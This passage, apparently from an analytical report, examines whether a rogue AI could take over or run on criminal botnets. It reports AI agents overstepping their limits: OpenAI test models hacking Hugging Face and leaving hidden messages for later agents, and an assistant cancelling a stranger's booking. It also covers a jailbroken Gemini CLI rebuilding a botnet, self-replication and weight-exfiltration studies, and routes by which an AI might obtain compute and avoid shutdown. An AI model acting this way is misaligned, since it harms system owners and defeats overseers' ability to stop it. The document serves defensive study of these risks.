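The critics also doubted that an AI could copy a model of hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network without anyone noticing, and Watkins thought the largest models needed too many resources to replicate at all. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. Their reply is reasonable for companies that train AI models, which also have the best processors. In a home or a small office, such a transfer would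 look very odd.

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a network that was easier to spread through than most companies' networks, because any machine could reach any other. Dividing the network into sections would have limited the worm's spread considerably. But they deliberately gave the worm no way to hide. It left recognisable traces that security software could look for, and a criminal who built something similar would presumably try to remove them. The prototype has never run outside its isolated network, and the researchers haven't released its code.

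### Criminals who use AI

Break-ins involving AI also happened outside laboratories in 2026, and news reports called many of the agents rogue. An AI that hacks a company because a criminal told it to is a tool, not a rogue agent. One that does it to finish an ordinary task has overstepped, but it isn't rogue either, because it is still working for whoever set the task, and they can usually switch it off.

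In the most detailed case of criminal use, a Russian-speaking criminal used Google's Gemini CLI, an AI agent for programmers, to run a botnet of eight infected computers at a dental clinic. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes the case using logs of 200 sessions from March and April 2026. The criminal had told the AI that he was an authorised security tester. He asked it in Russian which machines were online or what files the dentist's computer contained, and it sent the commands to the bots.

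When security software began blocking the bots' connections, the criminal had the AI write a description of the existing system and then told it to move the command server. *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the new server was running six minutes later, but the bots hadn't reconnected. After he came back from a break, the AI found that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic and asked him to shut it down. All the bots were back online 2 hours and 40 minutes after his first instruction.

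The AI agent was moving a botnet for the person who already controlled it, so it didn't have to take the botnet from anyone. After a takeover, an intruder would have to learn how an unfamiliar control system works and repair it when something goes wrong. This agent, which is widely available, did both for this botnet with little help. A system with millions of bots and several layers of servers would be harder to learn.

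The same AI refused when the criminal asked it to build a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible. According to TrendAI, he gave up whenever he couldn't get around a refusal. An open-weight model might not have stopped him, since anyone can retrain such a model to remove its refusals.

Other attackers have given AI a larger share of the work. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. In June the security company Sysdig saw an attacker run an automated hacking tool on an AI server that its owner had left open to the internet. This gave the attacker AI reasoning without a botnet or payment. Researchers have counted about 175,000 such open servers in more than 130 countries. A rogue AI might use them in the same way, but it would only get answers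 from whatever model the owner had installed and would not gain a place to run itself.

### Agents that overstep their tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off and no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program they were allowed to use, got online through it, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into the company's systems to get them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

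This partly answers the critics of the laboratory studies. Nobody had planted the flaws, and Hugging Face had a security team, which detected and stopped the intrusion. The models were also newer and evidently better at hacking than any that Palisade tested.

While attacking Hugging Face, the models also got into four accounts on four other online services, using publicly exposed login details. They relayed traffic through one account for cover and stored data in another. A rogue AI might want a botnet for both purposes, but these models managed both with two poorly protected accounts.

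The models also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. In a separate test that day, another OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login for itself. An intruder that could recognise and use a neglected key might also get past a botnet's command signing.

OpenAI had missed several chances to intervene. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that its agents had for weeks been leaving messages for later agents in a tool meant for storing software, using them to exchange login details and methods of attack. Staff fixing a server problem deleted the messages without knowing what they were, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to the agents' activity, but those on duty decided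 that the test could continue.

Some agents overstepped while doing harmless tasks. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the waiting list. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of at least four more incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being told to. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. The agent that came closest to acquiring resources nobody meant it to have was an experimental one, in a study by researchers linked to Alibaba. According to Live Science, it got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

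Some specialists think "rogue" is the wrong word for these incidents. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that the OpenAI agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a test environment with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. OpenAI's investigation partly supports them, because it found that some models had received rewards in training after exploiting flaws in their surroundings, which can teach a model to do it again.

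This explains the behaviour but doesn't make it harmless, since a model that learned to hack by accident can do as much damage as one that was taught to. The better reason not to call these agents rogue is that OpenAI kept the power to stop them. After the incident, it deactivated and encrypted the research model involved. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to Ortutay how an agent might escape that control. It could arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware, either by paying or by using someone else's account unnoticed, and its developer would then be unable to switch it off.

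### Self-replication in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. Air and colleagues trace how self-replication lost its prominent place in these frameworks. Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and the 2026 version left it out of the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer holds up its release.

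In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI models' success rate on tasks related to self-replication rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate itself spontaneously.

Models have tried to copy themselves when researchers set up a situation that encouraged it. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, over half the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5% of trials.

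The companies have a reasonable case for their change. The ability to copy itself doesn't make an AI dangerous unless it also has a harmful aim and the access to pursue it, so a company may do better to test for those. But copying makes other failures much harder to reverse, because a developer can no longer switch off a misbehaving model once there are copies on other people's machines. I would give this problem more weight than it has in the current frameworks.

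Even a strict rule about releasing models would not have covered the most serious events of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and the research model that did most of the hacking was never meant for release. The models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiments were already public.

### No known botnet takeover by an AI

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an AI taking over a criminal botnet on its own initiative. The nearest case dates from October. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed AI servers to hijack and recruited other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* ("One order, 100,000 actions"; Antipov, 2026) apparently describes the same agent. As that title indicates, a person gave the order.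 The agent was also hijacking servers that their owners had left exposed, not taking bots from another criminal.

A quiet takeover of a botnet by an AI might have escaped notice, or its victims might have blamed a human rival. The Hugging Face case suggests that defenders can sometimes tell an AI attacker from a human one. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said publicly the following week that its own models were responsible.

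The public debate has been about AI building a botnet of its own. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down. He warned that groups of AI agents might capture the whole internet within six to twelve months and hold it as a lasting botnet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, found security specialists divided. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched", and others pointed out that the internet consists of many different systems that no single attack could capture. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought groups of agents could already do billions of dollars of damage by breaking into a few widely used software suppliers, which would also let them reach many machines without a botnet.

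Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised the most important objection here. An ordinary botnet costs its operator almost nothing to keep running, but agents need a model and computers to run it. A commercial provider can notice the activity and cut it off, and anyone using an open-weight model has to pay for processing power. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Guan and colleagues' worm avoided this constraint by running its model on the machines it captured, but only because some of the 33 had graphics processors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host the most capable models.

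The agents in the known incidents had little reason to take over a botnet. They were trying to get test answers, data or a place in a fitness class, and a stolen login or a single security flaw was enough. An AI that was trying to outlast its developers would have more reason. OpenAI has been notifying the owners of the services whose accounts its models used, and an owner can close such an account in minutes. An AI that depended on a few borrowed accounts could lose them all in a day, and might then decide that a botnet with a million replaceable machines was worth the effort of taking over.

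## Whether a captured botnet could run an AI model

An AI that had lost access to its developers' computers would need somewhere else to run, and whether a botnet could host it depends mainly on memory. To produce each word or part of a word, a computer has to read all or a large share of the model's weights. If the weights don't fit in memory, the computer must keep fetching them from slower storage, which makes the model too slow for most purposes.

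### Model sizes and device memory

The size of a model's file depends on how many parameters it has (the numbers that make up its weights) and how precisely the file stores each one. Developers often release models with two bytes per parameter. Anyone can compress such a model by rounding the numbers until each takes up little more than half a byte, though this usually makes the model slightly worse.

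The March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents lists the sizes of several open-weight models. A compressed model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, and a compressed one with 32 billion takes up about 20. An uncompressed model with 480 billion parameters takes up 964 gigabytes. The main file of WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world in 2017, was 3.6 megabytes, about a thousandth the size of the smallest of these models.

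The table compares these models with the memory that different devices typically have.

| Device | Typical memory | Compressed, 7 billion (4 GB) | Compressed, 32 billion (20 GB) | Uncompressed, 480 billion (964 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | Under 1 GB | No | No | No |
| TV box | 1 to 4 GB | No | No | No |
| Home computer | 8 to 32 GB | Yes | Only the best equipped | No |
| Gaming graphics card | 8 to 32 GB | Yes | Only the most expensive | No |
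| Server with eight data-centre graphics processors | 640 GB or more | Yes | Yes | Only newer servers |

These answers overstate what the devices can hold. A device also needs memory for its own software, so a 4-gigabyte TV box can't hold a 4-gigabyte model. The model needs more memory for the text it is working on, which is a lot for an agent that reads long technical documents. An ordinary home computer can hold the smallest model but will run it slowly without a good graphics card.

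The largest botnets consist mostly of the devices in the first two rows. Mirai infected cameras and routers, while Badbox 2.0, Kimwolf and XCPE relied heavily on TV boxes. Gaming computers would be much more useful. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs, would take up about 17 gigabytes if compressed as much as the 32-billion-parameter model. It would then fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, although the compression might make it less successful.

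### The memory of two million TV boxes

Kimwolf had about two million devices. If each were a TV box with 4 gigabytes of memory, together they would have 8 million gigabytes, enough to hold the 964-gigabyte model about 8,300 times. But a single box could hold less than half a percent of the model, even with nothing else in its memory.

Adding up the memory is misleading because the boxes are in different homes, linked by slow connections. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017, can read about 900 gigabytes a second from its own memory. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second carries 0.0025 gigabytes a second, which is 360,000 times slower. At that speed, sending the 20-gigabyte model from one home to another would take more than two hours, and sending the 964-gigabyte one would take four and a half days.

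This helps explain why the engineers Steinhardt consulted expected a large model running on scattered consumer machines to use only about a thousandth of the hardware's capacity. The jobs criminals usually give TV boxes avoid the problem, because a box can request an advertisement without information from any other box.

### Fifteen TV boxes that ran a model

An experiment at Anthropic makes it harder to dismiss TV boxes altogether. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes running a small model on cheap consumer devices. According to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (*AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型*, 2026), the researchers networked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory. Together the boxes ran a 26-billion-parameter model that was too large for any one of them to hold.

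The model produced 0.39 tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) a second, or about 34,000 a day. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested needed hundreds of requests to its model for each machine it attacked. If an agent made 300 requests and wrote 200 tokens each time, the 15 boxes would need about 43 hours for one target, plus the time to read the model's input.

Zhou and Freeman also expect an AI to spread slowly across such devices, taking days to double its number of copies. That would give defenders time to react, but an AI that doubled every three days would still have about a thousand copies after a month if nobody stopped it. Zhou and Freeman point out that it would also be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

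The researchers owned the 15 boxes and had set up the network between them. A botnet's boxes share their connections with people watching television, and they go offline when somebody unplugs them. The experiment shows that the boxes' processors can run a fairly capable model, but a botnet spread across two million homes might run it much more slowly or not at all.

The study also tested whether models could set themselves up on unfamiliar devices, which matters because a botnet's devices may come from dozens of manufacturers. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, from a small hobbyist computer to a machine with a powerful gaming graphics card. In a separate test, a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five attempts.

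Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the second test was easy. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) says the emulated devices didn't ask for a login, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the model in control was running somewhere else, from which critics conclude that the experiments don't demonstrate self-replication. Zhou and Freeman themselves wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

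The critics have a good case about self-replication, but their objections matter less for a captured botnet. The researchers made the devices artificially easy to break into, whereas an AI that had taken over a botnet would already have access to its devices. It would mainly need them to run a model, which the 15 real boxes did, though slowly.

A single TV box is much less promising. Researchers who tried small models on an Android TV device found most of those above 500 million parameters unsuitable. Saxton tried a compressed, 768-megabyte version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on a small computer that had 4 gigabytes of memory and already controlled part of his house. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but it turned "about a third" into 33 and then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and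 didn't exist. One evening's trial proves little about small models in general, but this one seems unlikely to be able to run a hacking campaign.

### Mining and hijacked AI servers

Criminals already use infected computers for one kind of heavy computing, mining cryptocurrency. In 2014, Huang and colleagues studied how botnets made money this way. Mining can be profitable on a stolen computer even when it earns very little, because the victim pays for the hardware and electricity.

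Mining also suits scattered machines unusually well. Each computer can try its own guesses without waiting for the others, and they lose nothing if it switches off. Machines sharing a model too large for any one of them can't work this independently. Although the income from mining botnets is good evidence that criminals can make use of stolen processors, it is weak evidence that an AI could run a large model on them.

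The comparison works better if each computer can hold a whole model, as some could in the March 2026 report's hypothetical botnet of gaming computers. A thousand such computers could run a thousand copies of a fairly small model without needing fast connections between them.

A copy running on a home computer would be interrupted often, though, since little more than a quarter of Torpig's computers were online at any moment. A mining program can also slow down while the owner plays a game, but a 20-gigabyte model takes up 20 gigabytes of memory the whole time it is running. If that leaves no graphics memory for the game, the owner will probably look for the cause.

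In 2022 Zhao and colleagues proposed AIBot, a theoretical botnet that could carry out AI computing. Criminals have already captured much better hardware than home computers. In 2025 the security company Oligo described ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign that hijacked servers running Ray, a program that AI developers use to spread work over many machines. The attackers used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. A few dozen of these servers could be more useful to a rogue AI than all of Kimwolf, because a single server with enough graphics processors can hold a model too large for any TV box.

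Guan and colleagues' worm, described in *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026), also relied on captured graphics processors. But a business that pays for such expensive hardware is more likely than a household to notice an intruder.

### A seller who offers AI on a botnet

At least one person has advertised a botnet as a way to run AI. *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026) describes the advertisement, which the security company Flare found on an underground forum. Morag, a researcher at Flare, had not previously seen anyone offer AI computing through a botnet.

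According to the advertisement, Mycelium examines each infected machine and assigns it suitable work. Machines with access to a stolen account at a commercial AI company get the most demanding jobs, such as writing messages to deceive a particular executive. Machines that can run a small model locally write spam and summarise text. Machines with only an ordinary processor prepare data or search for new targets.

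The seller provided no code and no evidence that the software had ever run, and Flare found no other mention of it. Morag thinks parts of the post look wildly exaggerated and that its author probably had an AI polish the text. But he considers the design feasible because other criminals have already used most of the components separately. That is a reason to take the idea seriously, though getting so many components to work together on unreliable machines is probably the hardest part.

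The advertisement is informative even if it is entirely fictional. It describes a botnet that uses stolen accounts to send the harder AI work to commercial companies and gives the easier jobs to the infected computers. The seller was trying to make the botnet sound as impressive as possible, but didn't claim that the infected computers could match a commercial model.

### What a botnet could provide instead

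A rogue AI could still make extensive use of a botnet of weak devices if it ran elsewhere. The March 2026 report predicts that an agent working on the public internet would keep its weights on its own computers. The agent could leave a small program inside a victim's network to carry out instructions from outside, much as existing malware does. Almost any bot can run such a program.

Bots also give their operator somewhere to send traffic from, which doesn't take a powerful processor. MITRE ATT&CK's *Quad7 Activity*, an entry in a public catalogue of hackers' methods, describes a network of infected home and small-office routers that several groups linked to China have used to guess passwords. Microsoft reported that one group then used passwords obtained through the network to target organisations in North America.

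A small botnet can also be enough to search the internet for vulnerable systems. Constantin (2026), in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*, reports that a botnet called JDY starts looking for them within hours after a new security flaw is announced. JDY has less than a thousandth as many devices as Kimwolf, and most of its devices are in the United States.

Botnet operators can also make money by using TV boxes as residential proxies. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) reports security experts' warnings that the Superbox, a streaming device sold for about $400 at large American retailers, is used this way.

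Money may be the most useful thing a botnet could give an AI that needs compute. Sality's own machines could never have run a model that needed a server with eight modern graphics processors, but CrowdStrike estimates that Sality stole at least $150,000. If such a server rented for $25 an hour, that sum would pay for 6,000 hours, or about eight months of continuous use.

Home and office computers may also contain logins to services that have the hardware an AI needs. Malware that steals bank passwords, as Torpig did, can also collect logins for commercial AI services or for cloud services, where people rent computers. A botnet's value to a rogue AI could therefore depend on whose computers are in it, since the infected laptop of a developer with a large cloud account could be more useful than a million TV boxes.

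An AI that had its own weights could use a stolen cloud account to rent graphics processors at the victim's expense and run itself on them. A stolen login to an AI service would only give it answers from the company's own model, and the company could see the questions and close the account.

### Easier ways to get compute

The March 2026 report ranks renting cloud processors and stealing cloud logins as the easiest sources of compute, but both still present difficulties. The largest cloud companies check customers' identities and look for suspicious use. When Black and colleagues tested agents in 2025, many could navigate the companies' systems but had trouble with the identity checks. Smaller marketplaces take cryptocurrency and may check customers less, but they have much less to rent. One claimed to have hundreds of H100s, a processor common in AI data centres, while a company training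 a large model may use tens of thousands.

Long contracts would guarantee a supply of computing power, but cloud companies would usually want to deal with an established business. Buying processors and installing them in a building would give an AI more control over them. But the AI would have to find people to do the physical work, and according to the report, those workers could steal the processors.

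Stolen cloud logins avoid many of these problems, and criminals have already used them to mine cryptocurrency and run up bills for AI services. But a sudden jump in use can alert the cloud company, which can then cut off the intruder at once. According to the report, universities and national laboratories could also be attractive targets because they have a lot of computing power and often weaker security than commercial cloud companies.

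The report's ranking is a judgment about how easy each method would be, and nobody has tested them all against one another. But the difference in hardware makes the ranking convincing. A single stolen account could provide processors that can hold a large model and exchange data quickly, which a million captured TV boxes would not.

The case for botnets is stronger if staying online matters more to an AI than speed, because no single company can switch off computers in a million homes the way a cloud company can shut down a whole account at once. But the operator's servers are often a weak point, as the takedowns of Emotet and QakBot showed, and a botnet that loses them may become useless just as suddenly. An AI might have a botnet as well as rented computers, but for now it would have little reason to rely on the botnet for its own processing.

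### Smaller models

Botnets would become more useful for computing if capable models got smaller. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, measured how quickly this has been happening. He collected scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests of skills including mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

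After another tenfold fall, a 2-gigabyte model would match a compressed model that takes up 20 gigabytes today, and many TV boxes could hold it. But 35% was not an especially good score; the best model on the leaderboard got 52%. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned their models to do well on such tests without making them much more useful.

Small models also tend to know fewer facts, and an agent needs to know many to get into an unfamiliar device. Good software can partly make up for this. The March 2026 report cites an experiment in which small models with specialised hacking software outperformed larger models without it, so a model's size is an unreliable measure of how dangerous it is.

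According to 爱范儿, Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The forecast assumes that small models keep gaining 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests GLM-5.2 passed left out some security steps, so a model that matched it might not be able to spread in the real world. A high overall score doesn't guarantee skill at spreading either.

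Even compressed, a model with 30 billion parameters would take up nearly 19 gigabytes, which is still far too big for one TV box but fits on a good gaming graphics card. If the forecast is right, botnets of gaming computers would become useful well before botnets of TV boxes. Defenders may then have reason to worry more about a modest cryptocurrency-mining botnet than about another botnet like Kimwolf.

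Smaller models wouldn't directly help a rogue AI that was itself one of the largest. The rogue AI could put a smaller open-weight model on the bots and give it instructions, but that model would be a different AI, with less ability and possibly different aims. The rogue AI could train a small model to behave more as it wanted, but that would take hardware that a botnet of home devices lacks.

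## What botnet takedowns would do against a rogue AI

A botnet of home devices could give a rogue AI cover and some income, even if the devices couldn't run a large model. A takedown would remove both, but criminals often recover from takedowns, and an AI might recover faster.

### How long takedowns last

The best measurements come from studying websites that sell DDoS attacks, some for a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined the most extensive police action against these sites up to that time. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest sites, which took half of the working sites offline. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more addresses. The researchers, some of whom had helped the police rank the sites beforehand, compared two years of attack counts from four sources: two networks of decoy servers,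 a company that defends its customers against DDoS attacks, and the sites' own published totals.

Of the 48 sites seized in the first wave, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 sites seized in the second wave came back, typically within two days. Their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, so the seizures did hurt these businesses. Weekly attacks recorded by one network of decoys fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 after the first wave, and the sites' own totals fell from about 55 million to 45 million. Attacks recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

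Even the six-week decline may overstate what the police achieved, because DDoS attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Customers seem to have found other sellers or other methods. Two sites that accounted for over half of the reported attacks survived both waves of takedowns.

An earlier seizure of 15 sites, in December 2018, also reduced attacks for only a few weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found many alternatives online afterwards, including one at an address registered six months earlier but unused until the seizure.

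A botnet should be harder to restore than a website, because the operator has to reconnect the bots as well as the customers. *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*, by the security company Bitsight, supports this. Bitsight had been recording an average of 1,559 attack commands a day to Aisuru's bots since February 2026. The commands stopped on 19 March, the day of the American, Canadian and German operation, and resumed in mid-April at an average of 521 a day, a third of the earlier rate. Bitsight lost its own connection to the botnet for those three weeks, so it may have missed some activity, but it continued to record fewer attacks for months.

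This is a better result than the police achieved against the attack-for-hire sites. But it covers only one botnet, and Aisuru's customers could have gone to a competitor. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* reports that researchers at Nokia had found a new botnet spreading among TV boxes the day before the operation. In late June, Aisuru's operators began using their bots to install proxy software on poorly protected Android devices. The takedown had reduced their attacks, but they were now collecting home internet connections to hide behind, which a rogue AI would probably find more useful than the attacks.

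### The devices RapperBot left behind

In August 2025 US authorities arrested an Oregon man on suspicion of running RapperBot, a rival of the Aisuru botnet, and seized its command servers. Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet* reports that this left up to 95,000 infected devices without an operator, and that Aisuru's operators took more than a quarter of them. Damian Menscher, a Google engineer, said rival operators tried to take over the machines "as fast as possible". Hamid's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* credits the account to The Wall Street Journal.

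Roland Dobbins of the network company Netscout told Krebs on Security (2025) that restarting and cleaning such devices wouldn't have helped much, because something else generally infects them within minutes once they're plugged back in.

The police action against RapperBot seems to explain only a small part of Aisuru's growth. A quarter of RapperBot's 95,000 devices is about 24,000. According to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*, the average number of active Aisuru bots rose from about 50,000 to 200,000 within weeks at around that time. If the two counts are comparable, RapperBot's devices account for about a sixth of the increase. Aisuru also had other ways to grow. XLab reported that one of Aisuru's operators had broken into a router maker's update server that April.

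A rogue AI could try to collect devices after a takedown in the same way, but it would have to compete with established gangs for them. Griffioen's study of Mirai suggests that the larger botnets usually win such competitions.

### Operation Endgame

Police have responded to these recoveries with repeated takedowns. Operation Endgame began in May 2024 with four arrests, 16 searches and simultaneous action against several botnets that criminals used to install other malware. A year later it took down about 300 servers and 650 web addresses and issued warrants for 20 people. According to *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, published on Operation Endgame's own website, the 2025 action targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first one. Spamhaus lists one program, Bumblebee, as a target in both years.

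In November 2025 the police took down another 1,025 servers. The next large action, in June 2026, targeted three programs that help criminals get into computers. SocGholish spreads through fake browser updates on hacked websites, StealC steals passwords, and Amadey is the botnet program that Secret Blizzard used to reach Ukrainian military computers. Microsoft had linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in two weeks of May. The authorities and their private partners acted against 326 servers and 142 web addresses, and restricted the use of cryptocurrency worth more than €41 million.

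Police acted against StealC again five months later. Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks* reports the removal of 102 StealC servers in November 2026, in the same round of takedowns as Gootloader. The announcement says this continued the June effort, so it's unclear whether StealC's operators had rebuilt or the police had missed some servers the first time. *Europol takes down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC* notes that Europol announced no arrests in this round.

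Counts of seized servers measure police effort better than they measure results. In the SocGholish takedown, police cleaned 14,971 infected websites, but the login details of 1.4 million websites had leaked. The number cleaned was only about 1% of the number that criminals might be able to enter with a stolen password.

Some of the researchers who measured the attack-for-hire takedowns defend this kind of persistence in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), arguing that police should aim to keep the criminal market from ever feeling stable because a single decisive blow is unlikely. This makes sense against people, who can quit. Of the first 48 sites taken down, 23 never came back, and one operator was soon looking for programming work. A rogue AI that needed a botnet to survive could not switch to other work in the same way.

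### Servers, operators and devices

Arrests and warnings work partly by frightening people. After Operation Endgame seized a customer database from the Smokeloader botnet, police used it to find people who had paid for installations and detained or questioned some of them. In April 2026 European police emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop launching DDoS attacks, according to a report cited by the security company Aviatrix. An AI can't be jailed and might not care about a warning. Arrests could still remove the people who sold it access or moved its money, and freezing its cryptocurrency would hurt it as much as it would a criminal.

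Seizing servers would work against an AI if its bots depended on them, but police might be too slow. They spent nearly two years preparing to take over Emotet, which returned ten months later. The criminal who used Gemini at a dental clinic had a replacement command server running in six minutes. An AI that noticed one seizure could move its remaining servers before a court had approved the next seizure.

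But a new server is useful only if the bots can find it. The dental clinic's eight bots took more than two and a half hours to reconnect. In the week of 24 March 2026, Bitsight counted 123 new addresses for Aisuru's servers, apparently because the operators were trying to replace lost ones. When the botnet returned, it relied on roughly one server at a time and sent far fewer orders. Speed would help an AI most if it detected the preparations for a takedown and moved its bots beforehand. If defenders cut every route to the bots at once, as they did with GameOver Zeus, reacting within minutes may be too late.

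Seizures and arrests do not reduce the number of devices that a newcomer could infect. The number falls only when someone fixes or replaces the devices. A household may never fix a flaw in an old camera, and even organisations with technical staff are slow to fix theirs. The March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents cites an industry study in which organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using. Attackers took an average of five days to start exploiting a flaw.

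Internet providers are better placed to act, and they have their own reason to. By October 2025 most of Aisuru's attack traffic came from devices on American networks, and Krebs on Security reported that it was sometimes heavy enough to slow down other customers' connections. Providers had mostly prepared for incoming attacks, and many were much less ready for outgoing ones. If they learned to block outgoing attacks, however, an infected camera might stop slowing other customers' connections but still work as a proxy, so an AI that only needed to hide where its traffic came from could keep using it.

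### How defenders might notice a new controller

Defenders who watch a botnet could be the first to notice someone else taking it over. A sudden drop in the number of bots contacting a sinkhole might mean somebody has redirected them. But while a botnet is working normally, its operator usually holds the important addresses, so only some of the bots may contact the sinkhole.

A program that poses as a bot can collect more information because it receives the operator's orders. Bitsight's monitoring detected the sudden end of Aisuru's attacks in March and its move into proxy software in June. If a rogue AI took over a botnet, the same kind of monitoring might detect a new set of servers, or show that TV boxes that had always faked advertising traffic were now searching for AI servers.

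All of these changes could have ordinary explanations. The operator might have sold the botnet, found a new customer or switched to another crime, as Badbox's operators did when an earlier scheme stopped making money. Bitsight connected Aisuru to Kimwolf partly because both used the same relay server. An AI with its own servers would leave no such link, and analysts would probably mistake it for a new gang.

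The March 2026 report suggests that defenders could try to recognise an AI by studying how an intruder adapts when a first attempt fails and how it checks whether it has succeeded. They could also set up decoys. In one experiment the report cites, AI attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. The report describes finding reliable signs of an AI as an open research problem and acknowledges that there may be none.

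These signs would be especially hard to see on a botnet. Bots receive short, standard orders from the control panel, and an order to relay traffic looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it. The clearest evidence would probably be on the command server. TrendAI could describe the dental clinic case in detail because it had the logs of the criminal's sessions with the AI. Investigators would often get records like these only by seizing the server, so they might carry out a takedown before they knew they were dealing with an AI.

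Takedowns would make a rogue AI's takeover of a criminal botnet less of a problem, because they shut out whoever is in control. The Moobot operation, for example, shut out both criminals and spies.

### Proposals for dealing with a rogue AI

Other responses depend much more on knowing who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND in which players acted as senior American national security officials. They first advised the president on a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computers around the world.

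The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they gave priority to quickly finding out who or what was responsible. They also wanted backup systems for essential services, better ways to analyse AI models, and a plan to find, track and shut down compromised machines. They said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. Many doubted that anyone could respond effectively once the agents had spread as widely as the scenario supposed.

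The exercise can't show how likely such a spread is, because the players had to assume it. It does suggest that police experience with botnets would be valuable in a crisis. The QakBot takedown was a small version of the plan the players said was missing, but an AI's copies, unlike QakBot's bots, might not accept updates from whoever holds the operators' keys.

The March 2026 report proposes disrupting rogue agents mainly by limiting what they can buy and reach. Cloud companies and payment services would tighten their identity checks to account for AI agents, and network operators would interfere with the agents' communications. Defenders might also exploit the weaknesses of AI models, for example by planting files that give an agent false beliefs. The report presents these countermeasures as starting points for research, since nobody has tested them against a rogue AI of this kind.

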